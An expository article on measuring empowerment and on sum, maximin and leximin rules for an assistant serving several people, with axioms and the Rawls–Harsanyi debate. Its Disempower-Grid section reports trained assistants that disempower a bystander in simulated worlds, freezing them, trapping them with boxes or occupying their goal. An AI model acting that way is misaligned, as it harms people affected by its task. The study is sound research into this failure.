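# Maximin and threshold rules for sharing empowerment among several people

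## Measuring what several people can do, and how one person's gain costs another

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's choices can determine what happens, whatever the person wants. Researchers have proposed it as an aim for AI assistants because an assistant can rarely be sure what someone wants, and because wants change. Keeping a person's options open helps them under many different goals. An assistant helping one person can choose the plan that leaves that person most empowered. When it helps several people, a plan may widen one person's options and narrow another's, so the assistant needs an aggregation rule, which ranks the possible results for the whole group. The simplest rule adds everyone's empowerment together. Maximin rules rank plans by the position of the least empowered person, and threshold rules (philosophers call them sufficientarian)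 give priority to bringing people up to a fixed level. All of these rules require first measuring each person's empowerment.

### Empowerment in bits

The measure dates from 2005. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, wanted a single function that could tell any organism or robot which situations to prefer, without a designer tuning it to each task. One of their examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players attended to mobility, the number of moves open to them. Counting moves is not quite enough, though. Two moves may lead to the same result, and one move may lead to different results on different occasions. So they turned to information theory, treating an agent's actions as a signal sent and what the agent later perceives as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

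$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is what the agent senses when the sequence ends, though later papers commonly take $S$ to be the state of the world. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits that $S$ carries about $A$. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over action sequences, so it measures what the agent could do, not what it usually does.

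If a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes with certainty, their empowerment is $\log_2 k$ bits. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Here each action determines the outcome, so no uncertainty remains. The uncertainty beforehand is greatest when all $k$ outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals $\log_2 k$. Someone who can choose among four doors, all of which open, has 2 bits, and each doubling of the number of doors adds one bit. Someone who faces the same outcome whatever they do has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

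Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable effects. A light switch that always works gives a person 1 bit. If the switch does the opposite of what the person wants one time in ten, it gives about 0.53 bits. If a coin toss decides the light whatever the person presses, empowerment is zero, even though the light can still end up on or off.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment from effective empowerment, which researchers sometimes conflate. Potential empowerment is the quantity defined in 2005, the most control a person could have from a given position. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular way of acting produces. A hiker on a summit with trails in every direction has high potential empowerment, and taking different trails on different days gives the hiker effective empowerment too. Effective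 empowerment cannot exceed potential empowerment, and it is much easier to estimate at scale, so experiments often report it.

Their proofs also show that, in worlds with finitely many states, high potential empowerment, measured in bits, guarantees some ability to adapt to a goal that arrives later, provided the possible goals are not biased toward particular outcomes. If they are biased, a highly empowered position may give none. For example, a person might be able to reach sixty-four outcomes but none of the ones that people tend to care about.

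### Goals, reliability and imperfect choosers

That gap is what Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out to close. They complain that channel capacity has no clear reading as the ability to attain goals, and they build their measure from goals directly. A goal is any set of states of the world that someone might want. For each possible goal $g$, the assistant works out a capability $C_g$, roughly the probability that the person would attain $g$ if they tried, with a discount for delay. The value is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. The calculation uses a model of how the person behaves when pursuing $g$, of how other people behave, and of the assistant's own policy. Individual power is then

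$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

A person who can attain any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits, exactly as before.

A few requirements determine most of the formula. The first are that power depends only on how attainable the various goals are, that it rises with the attainability of each, and that adding an unreachable goal to the list changes nothing. Together with an independence condition, these make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. Heitzig and Potham also require that shifting attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, and that discounting every goal equally leaves rankings unchanged. Both hold only if each term is the goal's attainability raised to an exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from a last requirement, that power in two unrelated areas of life should add up.

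The requirement about shifting attainability is the contestable one. It implies that a sure thing plus an impossibility is more power than an even chance at each of two goals. Someone choosing between careers might reasonably disagree. Heitzig and Potham are after reliability, and their preferred exponent, $\zeta = 2$, makes it count heavily. With "light on" and "light off" as the only goals, a light stuck on gives 0 bits, and a light that a coin toss controls gives −1 bit. They defend the value by symmetry: a person who fully controls $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits, so a person for whom chance fully controls them should have the same amount with a minus sign. (If the list of goals covers every state, including the present one, at least one goal already holds and the total cannot fall below zero.)

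The other addition accounts for people who make mistakes. Channel capacity always rises as the menu of distinct, reliable options gets longer. Heitzig and Potham instead model a person whose probability of picking the right item falls as the menu grows. At a moderate level of accuracy ($\beta = 3$, with $\zeta = 2$), their formula gives about 1.8 bits for a menu of 5, peaks at 2.4 bits for a menu of 19, and falls to 1.5 bits for a menu of 100. Channel capacity for 100 options is 6.6 bits. The lower figure is more believable because people find it hard to choose from long menus.

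The drawback is that somebody has to supply the list of goals and the model of behavior. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the result, since some goals come in many more variants than others, and they sketch an alternative that makes every state a goal. This distortion is a greater concern when several people are compared. If the list divides Ben's hobby into forty goals and Ana's into two, Ben will look more empowered than Ana only because of how the list was divided. Their formula for combining people's individual figures, which favors the less empowered, is a separate step, so any bias in those figures carries over into the combined result. The two measures agree when people can bring about each outcome with certainty and each outcome counts as one goal, and the bits in the example below can represent either measure.

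### Help for one person at another's expense

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives a theoretical reason why one person's empowerment can reduce another's when their interests are directly opposed. A player's POWER is the best result they could get with everyone else's strategy held fixed, averaged over the goals they might have. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total exactly when every player is already playing a best response to the others.

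For example, two beginners are playing chess, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, so that rewards always sum to zero. Each plays badly enough that the other could win with perfect play, so each has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. As both improve, they stop making those mistakes and the sum falls toward zero. From then on, neither can gain POWER unless the other loses some. Stavrianos calls this tendency power-scarcity. A commenter under the post found the result rather obvious, but Alex Turner, who mentored the project, said he had expected the sum to always be constant.

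The more serious limitation is that a constant-sum game such as chess has conflict built in. Housemates share some aims and are indifferent to many of each other's, and Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards would not face the same scarcity. Experiments are needed to find out whether an assistant creates conflicts between people who are not opponents.

The researchers behind Disempower-Grid, a suite of small simulated worlds, did this in 2026. Each world holds a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help the user alone. They define bystander disempowerment by comparison with a reference assistant. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

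$$J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_{\text{assistant}}) > 0.$$

In the experiments the reference was an assistant acting uniformly at random.

The researchers generated 400 layouts on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. A fixed path-planning program moved the user and the bystander toward their goals. The researchers trained the assistant with reinforcement learning under one of two objectives: raising the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, or inferring the goal and serving it. Neither objective included the bystander. To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers tried each possible first move, let everyone move at random for the next two steps, and computed how much the person's final position revealed about the first move. This estimate involves no maximization, so it is a form of effective empowerment as Ji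 and colleagues use the term, and it understates what a person who plans ahead could do.

The share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander ran from 27% to 96%:

| What the assistant can do | Objective: user's empowerment | Objective: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighboring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
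| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. More capability did not always mean more harm, since under the empowerment objective the rate fell from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move boxes from anywhere, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. The researchers hypothesize that a goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and removes it, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander wanders at random, which gives the assistant less reason to intervene.

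In one run, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never had a reason to go to that corner.

In that last case, whether the assistant disempowers the bystander depends on the reference policy. An assistant that shuffles boxes at random will sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, so leaving the box alone counts as disempowerment by comparison. The same behavior would not count as disempowerment if the reference were an assistant that does nothing. A household that wants to know whether its assistant has wronged someone would first have to choose the reference policy, and no formula determines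 that choice.

The study also includes a theorem about when disempowerment arises. An action is a trade-off if it helps the user and reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least $\delta$. If the assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a cumulative amount of at least $\eta$, and everything else it does restores at most $\epsilon$, then the bystander loses at least $\eta\delta - \epsilon$. The theorem does little more than add up losses and gains, and nobody can know $\epsilon$ without running the assistant. But it correctly shows that the damage comes from an assistant that keeps taking trade-offs, not merely from a world that offers many of them.

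The experiment shows that training an assistant to help one person can reduce another person's control, even when the objective contains no hostility and the people are not opponents, as they would be in chess. These percentages are a poor guide to real-world frequencies, and the 96% does not estimate how often a home assistant would harm a flatmate, because the generator selects layouts in which boxes can trap the user, the grids are tiny, and the simulated people never learn to avoid the assistant, complain about it or switch it off.

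### The obvious remedy

To fix this, the researchers then tried rewarding the assistant for the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They ran this preliminary test on 110 further layouts, in which each person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant maximizing only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached the goal more often and the user less often.

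If the old objective served the user partly at the bystander's expense, a fairer one was likely to take something back, so the user's loss is not in itself an objection. The researchers leave open whether the exchange is a good one, and they acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for the weights. They add that the assistant would need to know what every bystander is able to do, which is hard in a busy street. Adding up people's empowerment has a further problem, which would remain even if the assistant knew everything and the weights were beyond dispute.

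### Three people in a shared house

Suppose an assistant manages the car, kitchen and spare room in a house that Ana, Ben and Chloe share. It must choose one of four plans for the coming month. Each plan has an empowerment profile, which lists each person's empowerment under that plan. The figures are invented, and the numbers in brackets are how many outcomes each person can bring about.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
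|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits (1) | 6 bits (64) | 4 bits (16) | 10 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit (2) | 4 bits (16) | 4 bits (16) | 9 bits |
| 3 | 2 bits (4) | 3 bits (8) | 3 bits (8) | 8 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits (4) | 2 bits (4) | 2 bits (4) | 6 bits |

The sum rule ranks profiles by total empowerment in bits, so it selects Plan 1. Under Plan 1, Ana has only one available outcome, so her month turns out the same whatever she does.

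The sum rule is impartial, since it counts a bit of Ana's empowerment the same as a bit of Ben's. It never passes up a plan that would raise one person's empowerment and lower nobody's. Because bits are logarithms, it also leans somewhat toward people with few options: taking Ana from one outcome to two counts for as much as taking Ben from 32 to 64. A rule that added up the outcomes themselves would be harsher on such people. The totals would be 81, 34, 20 and 12, and Plan 1 would win easily.

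The lean is too slight to protect Ana. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 1 takes away her only bit but gives Ben two more, so the total rises. If Plan 1 gave Ben 32 outcomes instead of 64, the totals would tie at 9 bits, and the sum rule would rank the plans equally even though Ana has some choice in one and none in the other. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying outcomes, and Plan 1 has 1 × 64 × 16 = 1,024 joint outcomes, against 512 in Plan 2. Ana's factor of 1 doesn't lower the product. Losing the last alternative therefore lowers the total by one bit, the same as any other halving, but it leaves the person with no say.

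If Plan 1 is the wrong choice for this house, the problem is the adding itself, since every number in the table is exact by stipulation and the sum rule already weights everyone equally. The assistant then needs another way to rank the four profiles.

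## Maximin and leximin defined

Maximin ranks plans by the empowerment of whoever has least. Write a profile as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, with one figure in bits for each person, and let $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ be the same figures sorted from lowest to highest. Under maximin, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ exactly when

$$x_{(1)} \ge y_{(1)}.$$

In the shared house, the lowest figures for Plans 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 2 and 2 bits, so Plans 3 and 4 tie for first place. The tie is awkward because Plan 3 gives Ben and Chloe one more bit each than Plan 4 and leaves Ana with the same 2 bits, yet an assistant following maximin has no reason to prefer it.

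Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, breaks such ties the way a dictionary orders words that share a first letter. If two profiles have the same lowest figure, leximin compares the second-lowest, then the third-lowest, and so on. Formally, $x$ is better than $y$ when there is a position $m$ such that

$$x_{(h)} = y_{(h)} \ \text{ for all } h < m, \qquad x_{(m)} > y_{(m)}.$$

Sorted from lowest to highest, Plan 3's figures are (2, 3, 3) and Plan 4's are (2, 2, 2), so Plan 3 ranks higher because its second figure is larger. The full leximin order is Plan 3, Plan 4, Plan 2, Plan 1. Plan 4 ranks above Plan 2 because its lowest figure is one bit higher, even though its total is 6 bits and Plan 2's is 9.

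Both rules compare positions in the sorted list regardless of who occupies them, so a plan that left Ben with 0 bits and Ana with 6 would tie with Plan 1. The least empowered person may differ from plan to plan.

### Two rules that resemble them

A rule that minimized inequality would instead select Plan 4, even though Ana has no more empowerment there than in Plan 3. The gap between the most and the least empowered person is 6 bits in Plan 1, 3 in Plan 2, 1 in Plan 3 and 0 in Plan 4. Barrett (2020) notes that people often see maximin as a highly egalitarian way of balancing equality against efficiency. This view fits the moves from Plan 1 to Plan 2 and from Plan 2 to Plan 3, where raising Ana's empowerment also narrows the gap. It fits less well when maximin selects a more unequal outcome. For example, maximin selects (3, 12, 12) over (2, 2, 2) because the lowest figure is one bit higher,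 even though the gap is 9 bits rather than 0.

Giving the worse-off extra but finite weight is also a different rule, though it can lead to the same choice. If the assistant counts the lowest figure three times and adds the others, the four plans score 10, 11, 12 and 10, and Plan 3 wins, as it does under leximin. But if Ben's figure in Plan 2 rises from 4 bits to 6, Plan 2 scores 13 and overtakes Plan 3. Under maximin or leximin, no gain for Ben could make up for the bit that Ana loses.

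### The axioms

Economists characterize ranking rules by the axioms they satisfy, and leximin is the only rule that satisfies a certain short list of axioms. The notation $x \succ y$ means that $x$ is better than $y$, and $x \sim y$ means that $x$ and $y$ are equally good.

Anonymity requires $x \sim y$ whenever $x$ and $y$ differ only in which person has which figure. The sum rule, maximin and leximin all satisfy it.

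The Pareto axioms concern changes that nobody could object to. Weak Pareto requires $x \succ y$ if $x_i > y_i$ for every person $i$. Strong Pareto requires $x \succ y$ if $x_i \ge y_i$ for everyone and $x_i > y_i$ for at least one person. Leximin satisfies both axioms. Maximin satisfies only the weak one, and Plans 3 and 4 are a counterexample to the strong one.

Separability requires that people whose empowerment is the same under both plans have no influence on how the plans rank. In symbols, if $x_i = y_i = c$ for some person $i$, then replacing $c$ with any other value in both profiles leaves the ranking of $x$ and $y$ unchanged. Maximin also fails this condition. Ana has 2 bits under both Plan 3 and Plan 4, and the plans tie under maximin. If she had 5 bits under both, the profiles would be (5, 3, 3) and (5, 2, 2), and maximin would rank Plan 3 higher. Ana's empowerment therefore changes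 the ranking, even though the choice affects only Ben and Chloe. Leximin ranks Plan 3 higher in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham impose the same three conditions on their formula for combining people's power: anonymity, strong Pareto (in their terms, a strictly increasing function) and separability (which they call independence). They also require continuity, which leximin lacks. Leximin ranks (2, 3, 3) above (1.99, 6, 6), and would still do so if Ana's figure in the second were 1.9999. Once that figure reaches 2, the ranking reverses.

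The most demanding axiom is Hammond equity, after the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose two plans differ only for persons $i$ and $j$, and $i$ has less than $j$ under both. Then the better plan is the one that gives $i$ more:

$$\text{if } y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j \ \text{ and } \ x_k = y_k \text{ for everyone else, then } x \succ y.$$

A change from $y$ to $x$ narrows the gap between the two people. The axiom doesn't limit how much $j$ loses or how little $i$ gains. The move from Plan 1 to Plan 2 is an example: Ana goes from 0 bits to 1, Ben goes from 6 to 4, and Chloe stays at 4. Plan 2 would still rank higher if Ana gained only a hundredth of a bit.

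D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, state the axiom in this strict form and note that it is stronger than Hammond's own. If Ana has the least under both plans and only Ben's and Chloe's figures change, the lowest figure is the same under both, so maximin ranks the plans equally. Maximin therefore violates the strict axiom, though it satisfies a version that permits ties.

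Hammond equity is much stronger than the more familiar Pigou–Dalton condition, which Heitzig and Potham adopt. Under Pigou–Dalton, transferring power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement if one gains exactly what the other loses and their ranking does not reverse. The condition favors (1, 5, 4) over Plan 1, but it does not settle whether giving Ana one bit justifies taking two from Ben, as in Plan 2. The sum rule violates both conditions because it treats even a one-for-one transfer as a tie.

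| Axiom | Sum rule | Maximin | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | yes | no | yes |
| Separability | yes | no | yes |
| Hammond equity | no | only if ties are allowed | yes |

### Why Hammond equity gives absolute priority

Suppose plan $y$ gives Ana 1 bit and Ben 20 bits, which is about a million outcomes, while plan $x$ gives Ana 1.01 bits and Ben 1.02. Hammond equity ranks $x$ higher because 1 < 1.01 < 1.02 < 20. A rule that added their bits but counted each of Ana's a thousand times would rank $y$ higher, with a score of 1,020 against about 1,011. A larger weight on Ana's bits would put $x$ ahead again, but giving Ben still more bits under $y$ would reverse the ranking. No finite weight is large enough for every case, so Hammond equity rules out all such weighted sums.

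For the general argument, let $a$ and $b$ be any two profiles for two people. Anonymity lets us write the lower figure in each profile first. Suppose that $a$ has the higher minimum, so $a_1 > b_1$.

- If $a_2 \ge b_2$, strong Pareto ranks $a$ higher.
- If $a_2 < b_2$ and $a_1 < a_2$, Hammond equity ranks $a$ higher.
- If $a_2 < b_2$ and $a_1 = a_2$, Hammond equity does not apply directly, because it requires strict inequalities. Choose a third profile $c$ with $b_1 < c_1 < c_2 < a_1$. Hammond equity ranks $c$ above $b$, strong Pareto ranks $a$ above $c$, and so $a$ ranks above $b$.

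The profile with the higher minimum therefore always ranks higher. When the minimums are equal, strong Pareto implies that the profile with the higher maximum ranks higher, so for two people the ranking is leximin.

Hammond equity covers only two people at a time, but in a larger group the worst-off person's gain may mean losses for several others. In the move from Plan 2 to Plan 3, for example, Ana gains one bit while Ben and Chloe lose one each. This move can still be split into two permitted steps, from (1, 4, 4) to (1.5, 3, 4) and then to (2, 3, 3). If a thousand housemates each stood to lose one bit, the move could be split into a thousand smaller steps, so the number of losers makes no difference. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved a general result of this kind. If choices that affect only two people are always equitable, in the sense that leximin captures,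 then so are all choices. The proof assumes that any pattern of welfare can occur and that the ranking of two options depends only on how people fare under those two.

Hammond had shown in 1976 that, given that last assumption, leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity. D'Aspremont and Gevers restate the theorem for their strict version, and Sen gives a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the rule is severe, describing it as a dictatorship of a rank, in which whoever is in the lowest position affected by the choice gets their way, even against everyone above them.

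### What has to be comparable between people

The second characterization in D'Aspremont and Gevers starts from an assumption about information instead of equity. It assumes that an observer can tell who has more than whom, under any plan, but can attach no meaning to the size of a difference. The ranking must then stay the same when the same strictly increasing function $\varphi$ is applied to everyone's figures, replacing each $u$ with $\varphi(u)$. The only two rules that meet this condition and also satisfy anonymity, strong Pareto and separability are leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which puts the best-off person first.

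The reason is that the observer knows only the order of the figures. If Ana and Ben disagree about plans $x$ and $y$, and Ana has less than Ben under both, that order is $y_A < x_A < x_B < y_B$. A suitable $\varphi$ turns any conflict with this order into any other, so the same person must win every time, either the worse-off or the better-off. A permanent tie is impossible because lowering Ana's figure in $x$ slightly would preserve the order and hence the tie, but strong Pareto requires the changed plan to rank below $x$. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with a minimal equity axiom, which they say "requires no comments".

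This affects how much the theorem supports leximin, because absolute priority here follows largely from a shortage of information, and only the choice between leximin and leximax depends on a view about equity. Similarly, if gains and losses are comparable between people but levels are not, anonymity and strong Pareto leave only the sum rule. Without any comparisons between people, the only orderings left are dictatorial, meaning one named person decides everything, as Hammond (1976) explains in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*.

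Maximin and leximin rank plans the same way whether the assistant counts outcomes or bits, because the logarithm is strictly increasing, but the sum rule's ranking can reverse. Suppose one plan gives Ana 1 outcome and Ben 32, and another gives each of them 8. In bits, the profiles are (0, 5) and (3, 3), with totals of 5 and 6, so the sum rule picks the second plan. In outcomes, the totals are 33 and 16, so it picks the first. Leximin picks the second plan on either scale.

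An assistant that measures everyone in bits has more information than either theorem assumes. It can compare both levels and differences, and bits have a fixed zero, which threshold rules need. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought full comparability was the natural assumption once an observer compares people at all, but they left open which further rules it would allow. For such an assistant, the informational argument no longer singles out leximin, so anyone who wants the rule has to defend Hammond equity on its merits.

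### How the least empowered person can change

Comparing levels is a lighter requirement than comparing differences, but it is still a comparison between people, and choices about measurement can upset it.

The designers' choice of horizon can change whom a maximin assistant helps. The horizon is the length of time over which the assistant measures what people can bring about. Suppose Ana plants one garden bed a day with either beans or peas, and Ben picks one of eight colors for his room on the first day and cannot repaint. After $n$ days the garden shows one of $2^n$ patterns, so Ana has $n$ bits of empowerment, while Ben has 3 bits at any horizon. With a horizon of one or two days, Ana has less, so the assistant would help her. They tie at three days. With a horizon of four days or more, Ben has less, so the assistant would help him, even though neither person's circumstances have changed.

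The discount for delay in Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same effect. Say one person can attain eight goals for certain, each five steps away, and another can attain four, each one step away. With their preferred exponent of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the first person about 1.5 bits and the second about 1.7. A factor of 0.99 gives them about 2.9 and 2.0. Their requirement about equal discounting does not cover this case, because changing the discount factor affects distant goals more than near ones.

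The level of detail in the assistant's description of the world matters as well. Suppose its designers refine the description of the house to record where Ana keeps her reading lamp, and under every plan she can choose any of four places. Her figure rises by 2 bits throughout:

| Plan | Original profile | With Ana's lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 6, 4) | (2, 6, 4) |
| 2 | (1, 4, 4) | (3, 4, 4) |
| 3 | (2, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3) |
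| 4 | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 2, 2) |

Maximin now ties Plans 2 and 3, and leximin selects Plan 2. The sum rule still selects Plan 1, because every total has risen by the same 2 bits. So although the sum rule gives Ana no priority, it is more robust than leximin to this kind of error. Leximin is more robust to a change of scale that applies to everyone. Adding a lamp with four places to each person's description would not have changed either ranking.

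Under leximin, a designer who wanted the assistant to favor Ben could describe Ana's life in finer detail until she no longer appeared to have the least empowerment.

### Sets of options without a common measure

We can always tell who has less from figures in bits, but often not from lists of options. If Ana can use the car and the kitchen, and Ben can use the car, the kitchen and the spare room, Ben has more. If Ben can use the kitchen and the spare room but not the car, neither set contains the other. Since the 1990s, a branch of welfare economics has studied how to rank distributions of such sets without relying on people's preferences. According to *Ranking Opportunity Profiles through Dependent Evaluation of Policies* (Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester, 2011), most of this work judges advantage either by inclusion, which leaves many pairs of people unranked, or by counting options.

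*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) makes the case for ranking sets by counting their options. It proposes three axioms: all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank. Counting is the only ranking that satisfies all three. For example, {a, b} and {c, d} must tie because adding b to both sides of {a} ∼ {c} gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}, and adding c to both sides of {b} ∼ {d} gives {b, c} ∼ {c, d}.

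Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting principle naive. The third axiom is the doubtful one, because a car adds less to a set that already contains a nearly identical car than to one that contains only a bicycle. Empowerment has the same problem, because when people can bring about each of their $k$ outcomes with certainty, $\log_2 k$ ranks them exactly as counting does.

The choice of measure affects even what counts as making two people more equal. In *The Measurement of Opportunity Inequality*, Ok and Kranich (1995) note that an equalizing transfer presupposes a judgment about who is richer. Their transfers give the poorer person access to something the richer person has and keeps. Suppose Ana has the car, and Ben has the kitchen and the spare room. Ben is richer if we count options. Ana can gain the kitchen, and then each can gain the option they still lack, so both end with all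 three. Now suppose that everyone ranks the car above the rest, and that the best option breaks ties in the count. Gaining the kitchen would put Ana ahead of Ben, and a transfer may not reverse the order. No transfer is permitted, so the pair can never reach equality this way. Ok and Kranich find this "very troubling" for any theory of the subject.

With counting in place, the rules from the shared house reappear. Kranich (1996), in *Equitable opportunities*, characterizes a rule for two people under which a distribution is more equitable if the difference between their counts is smaller. Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester show that, for three people, this rule and maximin belong to one family. Let $k_{(1)} \le k_{(2)} \le k_{(3)}$ be the sorted counts. Any ranking that satisfies anonymity, some priority for the poorest, and two further conditions places one distribution above another whenever it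 has the higher value of

$$k_{(1)} + a\,k_{(2)} + b\,k_{(3)}, \qquad b \le a \le 1, \quad a + b \ge -1.$$

| Weights | What the rule compares | Choice in the shared house |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 1$ | the total count | Plan 1 |
| $a = 0,\ b = 0$ | the smallest count (maximin) | Plans 3 and 4 tie |
| $a = 0,\ b = -1$ | the smallest count minus the largest | Plan 4 |

The formula doesn't specify how to break ties, so leximin over counts fits the middle row. The last row extends Kranich's rule to three people. It shares the weakness of any pure measure of equality, which is that it ranks three people with one option each the same as three people with a hundred each.

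Another approach starts with the options everyone has in common, which avoids deciding whose set is larger. Iturbe Ormaetxe, Herrero and Nieto (1995), in *Ranking Social Decisions without Individual Preferences on the Basis of Opportunities*, first compare the number of these common options and use further criteria only to break ties. They returned to the idea in *Ranking opportunity profiles on the basis of the common opportunities* (1998). Echávarri and Permanyer (2008), in *Ranking profiles of capability sets*, extended it by counting the options available to at least $k$ people, for each $k$, and comparing those counts lexicographically.

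When the sets are nested, the common options are the smallest set, so the rule agrees with maximin. Otherwise the two rules can differ sharply. Suppose all three housemates have the same two options under one plan, and under another each has three options that nobody else has. Maximin over counts selects the second plan, but the common-options rule selects the first because the second leaves no options in common. Choosing the first plan seems wrong if the options are private hobbies, but more plausible if they are things like voting in house meetings, where it matters that everyone can do the same thing. To apply the common-options rule, an assistant would need to track which outcomes each person can reach, and a profile in bits no longer contains that information.

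## The Rawlsian case for protecting the least empowered person

Anyone who wants an assistant to follow leximin has to defend absolute priority for the worst-off on its merits, and the best-known defense is a thought experiment. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing who in it they will be. He calls this situation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides all personal characteristics, social and historical circumstances, and what each person wants out of life. They still know the general facts of economics and psychology.

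Rawls argues that they would settle on two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* gives in his later wording. The first gives everyone an equal right to the basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle, and this is the part of his theory that resembles maximin.

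Behind the veil, choosing a plan for several people becomes a gamble, because the chooser doesn't know which of them they will be. Someone who picks Plan 1 for the shared house may get 6 bits, 4 bits or none, depending on whether they turn out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe. Plan 3 guarantees them at least 2 bits. Maximin is a rule from decision theory that compares options only by their worst results and selects the option whose worst result is best. A person who follows it behind the veil will rank plans by how much empowerment the least empowered person has.

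Rawls recommends maximin only for certain kinds of gamble. He illustrates the rule with three decisions, each of which has three possible results depending on the circumstances. In hundreds of dollars, the first yields −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, whereas the others risk losses of $700 and $800. It would do so even if those losses were very unlikely. Rawls thinks such caution makes sense when the chooser has no sound basis for probabilities, cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept some of the other options' possible outcomes. He claims that the original position has all three features to a high degree.

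### Doing without probabilities

In the shared house, it is natural to assume that the chooser has a one-in-three chance of being each person. Rawls rules out this kind of assumption for a whole society by making the veil of ignorance so thick that his choosers cannot list the possible positions, let alone say how likely each one is. An assistant's designers know more. They may not know whose house the assistant will run, but they can count housemates, and they could find out how often one person in a household depends on the others for the car. They therefore cannot justify ignoring the probabilities by pleading ignorance and would need another reason.

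The economist John Harsanyi thought that nobody could really ignore probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that your choice reveals whether you think the candidate's chance of winning is at least one half or at most one half. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin behind the veil of ignorance is acting as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst position, and Harsanyi sees no possible justification for that.

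He also shows how badly the rule works in everyday life. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that you can take only by flying there. The worst result of staying is a poor job and the worst result of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires you to stay, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. Following the rule consistently would also mean never crossing a street.

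Harsanyi keeps the veil and replaces the rule. His chooser has the same chance, $1/n$, of being each of the $n$ people, and maximizes expected utility. The value of an arrangement is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i,$$

which is the average utility of its members. With a fixed group of people, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum. If utility were simply bits of empowerment, the four plans would average 3.33, 3, 2.67 and 2, and the chooser would take Plan 1, as the sum rule does.

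Rawls also distrusts probabilities because such a basic choice has to seem reasonable to other people, including the choosers' descendants. Harsanyi uses the same requirement against maximin. If an ancestor had voted for maximin, every descendant except the worst-off could complain that the vote had deprived them of a drug or an education they badly needed. Justifiability to others therefore does not decide between the two positions. For home assistants, Harsanyi has the stronger argument about probabilities, because a designer who can estimate the odds has no excuse for acting as though the worst position were certain.

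### Gains above the minimum and losses below it

Plan 3 can be defended without ignoring probabilities, because utility need not rise evenly with bits. Going from no choice to some choice may matter far more than going from 32 outcomes to 64. The table below gives each plan's average value to someone with an equal chance of being each person, under three illustrative assumptions about what $b$ bits are worth.

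| Value of $b$ bits | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | **3.33** | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
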